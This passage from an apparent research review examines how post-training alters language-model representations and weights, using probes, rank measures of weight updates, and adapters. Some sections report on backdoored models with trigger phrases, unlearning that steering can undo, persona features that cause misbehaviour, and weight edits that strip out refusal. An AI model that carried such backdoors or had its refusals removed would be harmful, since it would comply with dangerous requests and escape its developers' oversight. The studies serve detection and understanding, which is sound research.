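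Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other at the text positions, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$ at every depth. At the final position, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. On the summaries and newspaper texts, however, the text-position test could hardly detect a loss, because most of those probes already had the maximum score. In four of the six families, post-training also reduced the information about authorship at the final position for at least one kind of text, so it changed the representation there as well as its use.

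### Answers that post-training repaired

Post-training improved the answers to a second question. Laubrock showed the models public statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether each was true or false. Two thirds of the way through the network, probes at the final position separated true from false perfectly in every base model (the maximum $d'$ of 4.54), but several base models' answers did not reflect this. The last column shows how much of the improvement the post-trained model's states at the statement could transfer to the base model, at the layer where they transferred the most.

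| Model | Answers, base | Answers, final | Largest share carried by the statement's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | nothing to repair |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 | nothing to repair |

The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words, so their figures are less reliable. The shares for OLMo 2 and Apertus come from swaps with the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint.

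The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time. To see what their answers might be based on, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. It ranked them the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. The probe's direction seems to track whether the city and country in a statement belong together, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, with $d'$ values of 0.69 and 3.05.

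This repair by supervised fine-tuning is only partly a case of reuse. In Apertus, most of it appeared at the positions after the statement, which fits a representation that stayed the same while its use changed. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mostly changed the representation itself. Placing the fine-tuned model's states at the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the repair, which shows that the base model's later layers could already use the improved states. The result hardly changed when the prompt gave the statement before the question, so fine-tuning had altered how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement in general.

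Post-training barely affected statements about miscellaneous facts. The base models' answers to these were already close to what the probes could find (for example, 1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so the models had little unused information for post-training to connect to the answer.

### Changing the readout with 2,000 examples

The negation and authorship results could differ because of what the fine-tuning data contained. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A pattern search can miss requests, and this comparison is only a correlation, so he also ran an experiment.

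He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Most versions also included about 2,000 judgments of German news texts, and the versions differed only in these judgments. One set had correct labels, another labelled the more formal texts as AI-written regardless of who wrote them, and a third had random labels. A fourth asked whether the text was about politics, business or society. The table shows the resulting $d'$ for authorship, averaged over three training runs.

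| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper texts | Summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correctly labeled news texts made the answers much better on news and summaries, but worse than chance on chat messages. Probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss at the text positions, so the representation of the texts had barely changed.

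Laubrock suggests that the reversal on the chat messages occurred because fine-tuning linked the answer to whatever marks AI authorship in news, so the answers followed those marks even where they mislead. To test this, he trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with the answers of those trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word or character frequencies in the same news texts gave weaker correlations, 0.32 and 0.43, and the probe's correlation stayed around 0.6 when he controlled for them. The fine-tuned answers therefore seem to have followed information that the base model already represented, beyond the surface vocabulary.

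This is the most direct evidence for reuse in the study, because Laubrock controlled the training and could predict which existing signal the answers would follow. It shows that a small amount of data can give a pretrained signal a new use, whether helpful or harmful. It doesn't explain the drop in the official fine-tuned checkpoint, since the version without added judgments did not reproduce it. That version was trained on only 2% of the original conversations, and its training adjusted a small add-on to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

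### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. One argument for it is that a few well-chosen examples, or just a suitable prompt, can make a base model reproduce much of a chat model's behaviour.

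The hypothesis predicts that post-training leaves the internal representations largely intact. Most of the evidence from dictionaries and from the refusal direction fits this. So does Laubrock's finding that, from the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at a text did not change the judgment of who wrote it. But the representation itself did change in the lower layers of Apertus and for negated statements, especially in OLMo 2.

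The changes were also farther from the output than "superficial" suggests. The weights that carried the authorship change were in roughly the first half of the network, and those that carried the negation repair were mostly in layers 9 to 16 of 32. The changes also went beyond style, making some answers much better and others worse. Laubrock's results therefore support the hypothesis about what the models represent, with exceptions, but not about how deep in the network the changes lie. The stitching evidence for authorship comes from only two models, and hybrids can behave oddly, so the depth of the change is less certain than the finding that most text representations survived.

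### Features that post-training makes stronger

Some pretrained features keep their role and become more influential. One example is entity tracking, which means following where each object is as a text goes on, such as which box holds the apple. Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened the original model's existing mechanism for this rather than building a new one.

Laubrock cites a similar case from Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), who used one model's published checkpoints to track its representation of whether it is being tested. The base model already had this representation, and supervised fine-tuning amplified it. Someone who examined only the chat model could easily mistake the representation for a product of post-training.

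Narrow fine-tuning can also amplify pretrained features. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that narrow fine-tuning on incorrect answers made pretrained persona features, which represent types of character, more active. The fine-tuned models then misbehaved on subjects the fine-tuning had not covered. If such a feature grows stronger in a chat model, the resulting behaviour may look like an old tendency escaping suppression, when the latest training has amplified a feature that earlier training had left weak.

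### Why reuse leaves nothing to hold down

A reused feature no longer pushes the model toward its old output, as in the worked example of the hostile message. Reuse therefore doesn't involve the conflict that can seem to occur when a chat model gives a wrong answer while its states contain the right one. For the same reason, reuse doesn't explain why a chat model slips into base-like behaviour.

The OLMo 2 training experiment fits this description well. The base model's answers about authorship were close to chance on all three types of text, so fine-tuning did not have to override an existing way of answering. It trained the model to answer the question using information it already had but did not apply.

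The drop in authorship judgments after ordinary post-training is harder to classify. A new component that cancelled the old readout at the positions after the text would also leave the text states intact, lower the sensitivity, and move with the later states in a swap. Ruling this out would require measuring whether the old path from the text to the answer still contributes in the post-trained model.

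The refusal direction raises the same difficulty. Post-training seems to have given a feature for harm a new effect, but no test described here shows whether the feature still has its old effects on the text. If it does, the feature would be promoting two outputs at once, and the refusal could be working against a tendency that is still active. Evidence that a feature has gained a new use therefore doesn't show whether the model suppresses the old one.

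## How small and how low-rank the weight changes are

Probes, dictionaries and patches reveal only the changes that appear on the chosen texts. The weights determine a network's behaviour on every text, so some researchers compare the two models' weights directly. If post-training mostly left pretrained features alone and changed how later layers use them, one might expect it to alter each weight matrix only slightly and in only a few directions. Some papers report low-rank changes and others report nearly full-rank ones, but much of this apparent disagreement comes from how they measure rank.

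### Measuring the change in one matrix

The weight difference for one matrix is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along an output direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix's squared size (the sum of its squared entries) equals the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$.

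Suppose $\Delta W$ has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. Its exact rank is 101, but a single direction accounts for half of its squared size, which is $10^2 + 100 \times 1^2 = 200$.

Exact rank is a poor summary of a real update, because a tiny random disturbance is enough to make every singular value nonzero. Researchers use an effective rank instead, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five versions of it. In the table, $p_i$ is the share of the update's squared size in direction $i$, and $q_i$ is the singular value $\sigma_i$ divided by the sum of all the singular values.

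| Measure | Definition | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 101 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$ | about 89 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the squared size | 81 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | about 4 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 2 |

The strongest directions dominate the result more in lower rows of the table, so the same matrix can look almost full-rank or almost one-dimensional depending on which row a paper reports.

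Any of these numbers also needs a reference point. For a matrix of pure random noise with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2},$$

which is 1,024 for a square matrix with 4,096 rows. An update of that shape with a stable rank of 400 might look diffuse, but it is much more concentrated than noise.

### Evidence for a concentrated change

One way to find out how much change a task needs is to restrict the training. Training adjusts only a short vector $z$, and a fixed random matrix $P$ spreads it over all the weights:

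$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + Pz.$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable values with which fine-tuning still gives good results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Aghajanyan and colleagues used this measure in 2021 to argue that fine-tuning updates have a low intrinsic rank, which would explain why training a small number of values can reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

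That result helped motivate low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of fine-tuning with less memory. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, so the change's rank can't exceed a chosen number $r$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on a broad mixture of instruction data, the closest of their experiments to ordinary post-training. In that experiment, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks.

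A low-rank change can be enough, but full fine-tuning can change every weight and may not produce one. In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older language model with states of 1,024 numbers, and then kept only the strongest directions of each $\Delta W$. The average score on eight language-understanding tasks was 89.4 with the full change, 88.5 with 64 directions per matrix and 86.2 with only eight, so most of what the models had learned for these tasks lay in a small part of the change.

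The strongest directions can also show what the training was about. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the top 20 output directions of $\Delta W$ from each matrix that writes to the residual stream, or 40 per layer. While the fine-tuned model processes text, the method records the range of cosine similarities between the model's states and each direction, and flags any input whose similarity falls outside the range so far. It needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

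In models with planted backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appears, the method flagged 93 to 100% of the uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign inputs. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so singular values don't reliably rank directions by importance.

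Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject. The method detected 36 to 95% of questions on the forgotten subject, depending on the model. Steering against the flagged directions partly restored hazardous knowledge in one model, so the training had bypassed or opposed at least part of this knowledge rather than erasing it.

The evidence is more limited for ordinary chat models. The top directions in instruction-tuned OLMo, Qwen and Llama models were associated with mathematical problem solving, emoji use, Chinese ideological content and writing prompts for an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan confirmed some of these by finding related material in OLMo's public fine-tuning data. These results identify topics that post-training emphasised, but they do not show whether it created new features or strengthened existing ones.

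### Evidence for a widespread change

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin et al., 2025) computed the exact rank of $\Delta W$ for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. $\Delta W$ had full rank for every MLP matrix and for the attention key and value matrices. For the attention query and output matrices, its rank was at most 46 below the full 2,048 in Gemma, but 1,788 below the full 4,096 for one query matrix in Mistral. The clear exception in Gemma was the token embedding matrix, where $\Delta W$ had rank 97.

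Some researchers argue that LoRA works because it limits how many numbers training can adjust, and that the low rank itself is not essential. To test this, they trained a random 0.05% of the weights and froze the rest. Mistral 7B trained this way reached 97.3% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with 97.1% with LoRA and 97.4% with full fine-tuning. A scattered change can therefore work as well as a low-rank one, at least on an easy task.

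Exact rank counts even the smallest directions, so the Gemma and Mistral figures are compatible with a concentrated update. Biderman and colleagues instead used the 90% energy rank, the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the variance. They continued training Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and examined $\Delta W$ during training. For one attention matrix they plotted in detail, the singular values, sorted by size, followed much the same curve for $\Delta W$ as for the base weights, and about 2,000 of 4,096 directions held 90% of the variance. Even after 250 million tokens, the rank of the change was 10 to 100 times higher than the ranks typically used for LoRA, and it grew with further training.

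LoRA was also less efficient on this task, needing 20 billion tokens at rank 256 to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion on a test of writing short programs. Biderman and colleagues analysed the spectrum only for continued pretraining, and they note that instruction tuning might produce weight changes of lower rank.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning can leave different structures in the weights even when they perform equally well. They took the strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and compared them with all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. A fine-tuned vector $y_j$ is an intruder dimension if

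$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the pretrained vectors and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. An intruder is thus a strong direction in the new matrix that resembles no single direction in the old one. LoRA introduced many of them among the top ten vectors of Llama 2 7B, at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, and mostly adjusted the strong directions that were already there.

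Intruders interfere with pretrained abilities. In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy dropped by 0.1%, while forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, fell by 33.3%. So about a third of the lost ability was still in the weights, and the intruders were disrupting it. Most chat models come from full fine-tuning, which is a reason not to treat LoRA experiments as a guide to their internals.

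*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the result for full fine-tuning. After Llama 3 8B was fully fine-tuned on common-sense questions, its largest singular values had grown, the rest had barely moved, and the top singular vectors were nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones. But the study compared only vectors with the same position in the ranking, which can change when singular values change. For example, if the entries of a diagonal matrix change from (3, 2.9) to (3, 3.1), its strongest direction switches from the first axis to the second. The same-position similarity is then 0, although both directions existed from the start. The intruder test searches all the old vectors, so it would find no new direction here. Reordering may explain the conflict, but the two studies also used different models and data.

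### How far the amount and kind of training explain the disagreement

Some evidence suggests that longer training spreads the weight change over more directions. The rank of the code-trained Llama's weight change grew with the number of training tokens. Among the RoBERTa tasks, MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same) lost the most accuracy under low-rank compression. With eight directions per matrix, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 83.7 on MNLI, but only from 96.3 to 95.4 on sentiment classification. Ryu and colleagues suspect this is because MNLI and QQP required about 37 times as much training time and much larger weight updates.

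Altaf tested the effect of the data more directly by fine-tuning two small base models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and SmolLM2 360M, on different texts with the same settings and number of tokens. Separate runs used instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, which leaves no sentence structure to learn. Altaf also ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, once with real preference labels and once with half of them swapped at random. The table gives the results for Qwen as percentages of the maximum possible rank, except for the last column.

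| Matrix | Threshold count | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Squared size in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3 | 54.1 | 9.7 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 53.1 | 9.3 | 4.0% |
| Code update | 97.5 | 54.3 | 9.4 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled-word update | 94.1 | 44.0 | 4.2 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 96.6 | 53.6 | 5.3 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 5.7% |
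| Random noise | 99.6 | 71.6 | 43.6 | 0.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 59.0 | 17.8 | 2.2% |

The instruction update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but 4.5 times more concentrated by stable rank. Its 90% energy rank is close to that of the pretrained weights, which matches what Biderman and colleagues saw in Llama. These updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so they are both high-rank and concentrated. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights.

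The kind of data mattered much less than the choice of measure. The instruction update does not stand out from the Wikipedia and code updates, and the most concentrated update came from scrambled text. Training on 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code made the change less concentrated in both models, which fits the evidence that rank grows with the amount of training. DPO produced the same shape and the same directions with real preferences as with uninformative labels. Altaf tested this on one model at a modest preference strength, but it means that a strong direction in $\Delta W$ may come from the training procedure and have nothing to do with the behaviour the developer wanted, unless a test like that of Zhong and Raghunathan connects the direction to a behaviour.

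The difference between two models' weights can be concentrated even when one was not fine-tuned from the other. Altaf subtracted the released base version of OLMo 2 1B from its instruction-tuned version. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00, so the developers had evidently fine-tuned a different base model. The stable rank of the difference was still only 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real update and 33.6% for noise.

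Stored weights can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding small changes. Developers usually release models in a format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can erase any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves 70% or more of the weights unchanged, though the updates to each matrix are nearly full-rank. Some of that sparsity could be real, but rounding can produce the same pattern.

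### Why a small change can reverse an old function

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix as follows:

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{chat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The change has rank one. Its size relative to the base matrix is $2/\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$, about 2%. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers, is $(10{,}000 - 1)/(10{,}000 + 1) \approx 0.9998$. Yet the change reverses the sign of the output for every input along the second axis. If a pretrained feature lies along that axis, the change inverts its effect, but a reader of the summary statistics would conclude that almost nothing had happened.

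Measures of the full matrix miss this change because both matrices have singular values of 100 and 1, so every version of effective rank is the same before and after. Wu and colleagues (2025) had treated an unchanged effective rank as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf replaced the real update with a random one of the same size and found that the effective rank of the weights still barely changed, although accuracy on grade-school math problems could fall from 60% to 5%. So an unchanged effective rank is not evidence that the old functions survived.

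Large parts of a real update can also be unnecessary. Rios and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yu and colleagues randomly reset up to 99% of the individual weight changes to zero with little loss of performance. A large change can therefore have little effect, and a small one can matter a lot, as when DPO cleaned up GPT-2 medium's output with only slight weight changes. The effect depends on which inputs a change acts on and what the later layers do with the result.

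### Modelling the change in computation

Instead of subtracting weights, a researcher can model how the outputs of a network's components differ. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, do this for the MLP blocks. They keep the base model's MLP frozen at each layer and train a small correction $T$ to run beside it, so that

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x), \qquad T(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i + c.$$

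Each term is a feature that reads the direction $e_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, and a sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero. The corrected network is also trained to match the fine-tuned model's internal states and next-token probabilities.

One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at 39.2% of positions. Giving the base model all of the fine-tuned model's weights except those in the MLPs reduced the disagreement to 28.5%, but this hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. Adding a sparse correction for the MLPs, with about ten active features per layer and token, reduced the disagreement to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% achieved by retraining the MLPs without a sparsity limit. The corrected models typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy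 that reasoning training had added.

A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 correction features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content, and only 8.6% were specific to reasoning. Hu and colleagues also traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of all features. Removing these features from the correction cut answer length by more than half, and accuracy did not drop on three of the four benchmarks. A distinctive new behavior thus depended on a small part of the change, while most of the change concerned subjects the base model already handled. The method covers only the MLPs, and the texts that activate a feature show where the computation is new but not whether the base model already represented the property.

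Adding a correction to the base output could easily give a false impression of suppression. In the matrix example, the base output along the second axis is $x$ and the new output is $-x$, so a perfect correction would be $-2x$. This looks as if the old output is still there and a stronger one opposes it, but the fine-tuned matrix contains only the entry $-1$ for that axis. Writing $W_{\text{chat}}$ as $W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$ has the same effect, because the sum includes the base weights whether or not anything in the chat model still works as they did. Neither sum is therefore evidence that the chat model opposes an old feature. This also limits weight-based evidence for the idea that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around pretrained abilities.

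### Whether the parts that change most are the parts that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared where a network changes with where its performance comes from. They fully fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion weights on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the attention patterns (using KL divergence) and how well the layer's states predicted the right answer.

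Li and colleagues looked for the parts that drive performance using edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if one connection between two components carried the activations from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of the original performance. Because the method is an approximation, they checked it with actual patches, which hurt performance much more than patching the same number of random connections did.

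The important components were concentrated in a few layers, which were not reliably the layers that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the link between the amount of change and causal importance as weak. One reason may be that their method scores components by how much the fine-tuned model needs them for the task, so a component that already did the job before fine-tuning can score highly without changing. Swapping states between the base and fine-tuned models, as Laubrock did for authorship judgments, is a more direct way to find the changes that alter behaviour.

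Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at an unrelated one, and in three of the models the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more components. When the researchers froze the shared components and fine-tuned everything else, the models kept part of the performance they would otherwise have lost. How much of an old ability survives depends partly on which components fine-tuning alters. These were narrow tasks on fairly small models, so the results may not hold for full post-training.

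## Abilities hidden under a learned wrapper

Nobody knows exactly which abilities pretraining gave a real language model, so it is hard to show that fine-tuning left one intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by working mainly with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a small change on top, which they called a wrapper.

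### Counting letters with a built-in shortcut

Some of the networks were built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. One program counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. The researchers know which letters this network's attention should pick out, so they can check whether it still does so after fine-tuning.

Other networks learned their abilities through training, as language models do. Each had about 3 million weights and trained on strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand symbols into longer strings. Special tokens at the start of each string named the task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters, and the right answer came at the end. The researchers controlled how often each task appeared. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's.

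They then fine-tuned the networks only on counting b's, and built a shortcut into the data. In a chosen share of the examples, the string contained exactly one more b than a. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in the string, a network can answer these examples with

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1,$$

without learning to count b's at all. Here $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper. A network that uses the shortcut will fail on strings where the counts don't differ by one.

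Before fine-tuning, the network counted a's with 100% accuracy and b's with 27.1%. The table shows its accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate.

| Fine-tuning examples with the shortcut | Counting a's | Counting b's, shortcut holds | Counting b's, shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 29.2% | 51.8% |
| Half | 21.8% | 87.5% | 23.7% |
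| 80% | 15.1% | 99.7% | 8.9% |
| All | 2.3% | 99.9% | 0% |

When every fine-tuning example contained the shortcut, the network learned to use only the shortcut. Its accuracy at counting a's fell to almost zero, so from its output, fine-tuning seemed to have removed the old ability. The drop in accuracy was much smaller when b had been common in pretraining. In a network where 30% of the pretraining examples of counting involved counting b's, accuracy on a's was still 97.6% after the same fine-tuning.

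### Finding the old ability intact

To look for the wrapper, Jain and colleagues used the product of each neuron's weights and their gradients to estimate how much deleting the neuron would lower the loss on the old task. They then pruned the highest-scoring neurons by setting them to zero. After fine-tuning at the small learning rate, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's, while accuracy on b's fell. In the Tracr network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. The pruned network still gave a range of counts, so it was not just repeating one common answer.

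Choosing neurons this way uses the right answers to the old task, so pruning is a slight form of training. Linear probes provide a separate check. They were trained to read the number of a's from the residual stream at the answer token, after each of the network's six layers. The state at that position can contain the count only if the network has already collected it from the earlier letters. In most settings, the probes did about as well on the fine-tuned network as on the pretrained one. They did worse when b had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher.

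Another experiment imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training discourages. The counting task had three task tokens. In pretraining, one was used for counting a's, b's or c's, while the other two were used only for counting a's. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count b's when given the first token. Afterwards it could no longer count a's with that token, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. In this case fine-tuning bypassed the old ability, and a different prompt could reach it without any change to the weights.

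The shortcut itself is closer to reuse, since the network still counts the a's, but here deleting a few neurons restores the old output.

### Reviving the ability with a little training

The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned networks on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. They used a low learning rate, reasoning that an ability that returns under such weak training was probably never lost. If b had been common in pretraining, the networks counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. In the hardest case, with b rare, this took about 3,000 steps. A control network that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to count a's with perfect accuracy, and only did so at the higher learning rate.

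Fine-tuning that directly targeted the old ability gave a similar result. The researchers trained networks to answer with the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's, and further training restored the correct answers about as quickly as before.

The researchers repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights that had learned to write children's stories from instructions, which could ask for a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method removed all stories with twists from the training data. A stronger method also added the instruction for a twist to stories that had none. The control model had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of the models' stories that had a twist as they were later trained on twist stories, as judged by a classifier with 92%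 accuracy.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed, higher learning rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| False instructions added, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| False instructions added, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Removing the twist stories left many twists in the output, so there was less to revive. The models with false instructions make a better comparison because they started at the same 12% as the control. They recovered faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so the gaps between the rows are uncertain. The loss on twist stories is stronger evidence, because it dropped sharply within 30 to 300 steps in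 the fine-tuned models and never fell as low in the control.

### Whether quick revival shows that nothing was removed

Jain and colleagues argue that if an old behaviour returns after a few steps of training, the earlier fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the ability behind it. But an ability could also return quickly because the network has a general skill that makes it easy to learn again. For example, a network that can count b's already has most of what it needs to count a's, whether or not it has counted them before.

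To rule this out, researchers need a control with the same general skills but without the specific ability, and the paper includes such controls. In the hardest counting case, the control needed only 1.5 times as many steps as the fine-tuned network, so general skill could explain much of that network's speed. That control had also learned only to count b's, while the fine-tuned network had practised four further kinds of task, some involving a's. A fairer control would have had the same pretraining except for counting a's. The control for the story models comes close to this, since it trained on the same kind of data without the twists.

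An ability might also revive quickly because the weights are still close to where they were when it worked. Suppose an ability works only if a single weight is between 0.95 and 1.05. Pretraining moves the weight from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning then moves it to 0.9. Further training has to move the weight by only 0.05 to restore the ability, compared with 0.95 from scratch. If the weight moves the same distance at each step, revival takes one nineteenth as many steps, even though the fine-tuned network could not perform the old computation at all.

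A researcher could test this explanation by damaging the ability with a random weight change of the same size as the fine-tuning update. If probes confirmed that the network no longer computed the count, and it still recovered as quickly as it did after fine-tuning, then recovery speed would measure only the distance between the weights. Jain and colleagues did not run this control. They did find that the Tracr network could not regain its old ability after fine-tuning at a high learning rate. But a high learning rate both moves the weights further and does more damage to the old computation, so this result fits both explanations.

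Relearning speed therefore does not show that the old computation still runs. The probes and the alternative task tokens are better evidence of that, because neither involves retraining the network.

### A behaviour that returned without its old mechanism

A behaviour can also return through a different mechanism. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion weights by editing the weights directly. They found a direction $d$ for refusal, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, and changed the matrices that write to the residual stream to

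$$W' = W - a\, d d^{\mathsf T} W.$$

The edit used $a = 1$ for the three Llama models, so their edited matrices can no longer write anything along $d$. For the other two models, the strength of the edit varied by layer. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 0.90 to 0.06.

Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on 262,144 ordinary instruction examples, of which they estimate that about 0.1% were refusals. That is only about 260 examples, but the average refusal rate rose to 0.61. To see whether training had undone the edit, they compared the update from this training, $U$, with the edit itself, $E = W' - W$:

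$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\langle U, E \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 0 if training leaves the edit in place and 1 if training fully undoes it. Across all 20 runs, which also included reinforcement learning and an edit for shorter answers, the score was at most 0.0079. The highest score came from a model whose refusal rate had fully recovered. Its rate was 0.60 before the edit, 0.04 after the edit, and 0.62 after training.

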